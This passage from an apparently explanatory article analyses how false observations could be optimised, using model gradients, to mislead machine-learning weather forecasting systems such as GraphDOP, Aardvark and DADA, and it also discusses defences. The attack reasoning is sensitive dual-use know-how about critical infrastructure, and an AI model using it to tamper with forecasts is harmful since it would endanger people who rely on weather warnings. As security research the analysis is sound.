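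The researchers used a reduced version of GraphDOP with fewer types of instrument. They trained it on one computer with four graphics processors and computed the gradients on just one. An attacker with the weights of such a system, or a good imitation of it, would not have to build a substitute for a weather centre's data assimilation. GraphDOP would also help an attacker who has to act in advance, because it can forecast what the other instruments are about to report.

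In the real-time prototype, the gradient reaches only the gridded values, so the attacker would also need to know how the software combines reports. If a grid value is the average of ten reports, each report gets a tenth of the grid value's gradient. Aardvark's satellite data also go onto a grid before they enter the network.

Trial-and-error attacks, which don't require the model's weights, could become faster. ECMWF says its prototype could in principle produce a forecast every hour. At that rate, 1,000 queries would take 42 days instead of the 250 days needed at four runs a day, although the weather would still change between queries.

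Defenders can use the gradients too. Laloyaux and colleagues suggest checking observations according to their calculated impact on the forecast, but have not yet tried it.

### What happens without a background

In the running example, a lone thermometer has a gain of 0.5 because the background is as accurate as the thermometer. A system without a background has to start from something less precise, such as earlier observations or the usual weather for the date. The table shows the gain that minimises the expected error in each case. A well-trained network should approach this gain. The thermometers have errors of 1 °C, and the other errors are illustrative.

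| Information available before the reading | Its typical error | Gain of a lone thermometer | Gain of one thermometer among ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 1 °C | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Earlier observations | 2 °C | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Usual weather for the date | 5 °C | 0.96 | 0.10 |

Removing the background can therefore almost double the influence of an isolated false reading, but it makes little difference where there are many accurate readings.

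How far real systems move down this table depends on how well past observations can replace the background. *Why we should condition denoising diffusion generative models on windows of past observations* (2026) argues that they can, and cites the observation-trained AIFS as a practical illustration, though it describes the run-in period as two days, not 30 hours. But Gupta and colleagues report that the developers of FuXi Weather, another learned system, found a background crucial when observations were sparse. AI-DOP may also come to use a background, since Boucher and colleagues listed "background cycling" among their next steps.

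A fixed observation window limits how long a false reading can affect forecasts. In conventional assimilation, the effect passes from one background to the next, though Allen and colleagues cite an estimate that it may in practice last as little as four days. A reading drops out after 30 hours in the AI-DOP prototype and after 24 hours at most in Aardvark. An attacker who spread small changes over many cycles would therefore have less time for them to accumulate.

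Forecasting directly from observations also removes the explicit smoothing that filters out fine patterns in conventional assimilation. GraphDOP's coarse grid does not necessarily replace that smoothing, because it holds 1,024 numbers at each of 40,320 points. These make more than 41 million values, which leaves plenty of room for detail finer than the grid spacing.

Forecasting directly from observations still involves some smoothing. ECMWF used its observation-trained AIFS to reconstruct the weather from 1981 to 2022, and Meteorological Technology International's *Machine learning opens new possibilities for global atmospheric reanalysis* reports that some features were smoother than in ERA5 and that the reconstruction had less small-scale energy. But smooth output doesn't mean that the network ignores fine patterns in its input, so it could still turn a fine pattern of false radiances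 into a broad forecast error.

A form of background check is still possible, because GraphDOP can predict a reading before it arrives. Laloyaux and colleagues compared these predictions with the actual readings. For surface wind, observations farther from the prediction generally had more impact on the forecast, but the impact fell for the most extreme ones. This may mean the network has learned to discount outliers, somewhat as the Huber norm does. The comparison doesn't show how the network would treat a group of false readings that agreed with one another.

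### Controlling some of the inputs

The computation now closely resembles an attack on an image classifier. There is one network, a list of inputs and a gradient for each input. The inverse feature-mapping problem largely disappears, because the numbers to be changed are the readings themselves. What remains different is the attacker's control. If S is the set of readings the attacker can falsify, the problem is

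choose δ to maximise J(y + δ), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for readings in S and δᵢ = 0 for all others.

For small changes, the largest possible effect is ε times the sum of |∂J/∂yᵢ| over S. In the pixel-space attack, the sum covers every input.

S could still be large. The satellite instrument in the earlier estimate supplied 200,000 readings in 12 hours, more than the 150,528 values in the toy classifier's image. But the classifier had only that one image, whereas other satellites, balloons and aircraft measure the same storm. A closer comparison would be a classifier that sees ten photographs of the same scene when the attacker can alter only one of them.

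How much the other nine help depends on how the network has learned to combine them. Suppose a network estimates the temperature from two thermometers in the same place. It could average them, with weights of 0.5 and 0.5, or it could use weights of 10.5 and −9.5, which give the same answer whenever the thermometers agree. If the first thermometer read 1 °C too high, the estimate would rise by 10.5 °C with the second set of weights, instead of 0.5 °C with the first.

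Training normally rules out such weights because real thermometers don't agree exactly. If their errors are independent and typically 1 °C, the second network would typically be wrong by 14 °C and the first by 0.7 °C. Training is less likely to rule them out when the inputs almost always agree. With independent errors of only 0.01 °C, the second network's weights would add an error of about 0.14 °C, which training might not eliminate if the forecast had much larger errors from other sources. Neighbouring channels of one satellite instrument can be closely related in this way, and an attacker who controlled the instrument would control all of them. A network could therefore use the redundancy between instruments sensibly and still be vulnerable to small changes in the differences between one instrument's channels. None of these studies tested for this vulnerability.

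### Differentiable assimilation

Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation (DADA), which Seo and colleagues used in their Tibetan Plateau experiment, is an intermediate case because it keeps a background but uses a learned forecast model to fit the observations. The background is a gridded state from six hours before the analysis time and can come from a physics-based system or from HealDA. The learned model forecasts from this state to the analysis time and then another six hours ahead. A second network, the observation operator, converts both forecasts into the readings that instruments would give.

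The program then measures the mismatch with the real observations, backpropagates the gradient of that mismatch through both networks, and adjusts the earlier state. It repeats this 100 times without changing either network's weights. The six-hour forecast from the final adjusted state becomes the analysis.

This gradient measures how the mismatch changes with the starting state. An attacker needs the gradient of a later forecast with respect to the readings. It should also be possible to compute, because the calculation is differentiable throughout, but the backward pass would have to cover all 100 rounds, with two forecast steps in each. That would take far more computation than one pass through GraphDOP.

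DADA also has no explicit B. Its score measures only the mismatch with the observations, and the result stays close to the background because the correction starts at zero and the program stops after 100 rounds. With the reported settings, each round would normally change a value by at most about 0.002 of that variable's usual spread, for a total of at most about 0.2. The correction then passes through a six-hour forecast, which favours patterns the forecast model can sustain. Some of the filtering therefore depends on the same learned model the attacker wants to mislead, so a pattern that exploits the model's quirks might get through more easily than it would in 4D-Var.

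False observations could still have considerable influence. When Seo and colleagues replaced the background with the average weather for the month, the observations recovered much but not all of the lost forecast skill. They also trained the observation operator on readings that had already passed quality control, so their results are little evidence of how the method handles bad data.

### Missing readings and false ones

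Most of the published evidence on robustness concerns missing data. Allen and colleagues removed different data sources from Aardvark and retrained the encoder each time. Without any satellite data, the estimated starting state became much less accurate for every variable. The most important satellite data came from low-orbit instruments that measure temperature and humidity at different heights. Because the encoder could adapt to each loss, the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a source failed without warning. Boucher and colleagues still listed the loss of an instrument among the challenges for AI-DOP in April 2026.

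Even a test of sudden data loss would not measure resistance to an attack. A gridded input can mark a missing value as missing, which lets the network rely on the others, but a false value looks like any other. Suppose the analysis combines a background with ten thermometer readings, all with independent errors of 1 °C. Its typical error is then 0.30 °C. Losing one reading raises this to 0.32 °C, whereas falsifying it by 7 °C shifts the analysis by 0.64 °C if the Huber norm is not used. Coordinated changes to several readings would shift it further.

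In the Tibetan Plateau experiment, researchers deliberately altered values, and the effect on the forecast weakened over time. They did not optimise the alterations to cause damage, and a pattern chosen using the gradients could behave quite differently. No published study appears to have computed such a pattern for AI-DOP, Aardvark or DADA and measured its effect.
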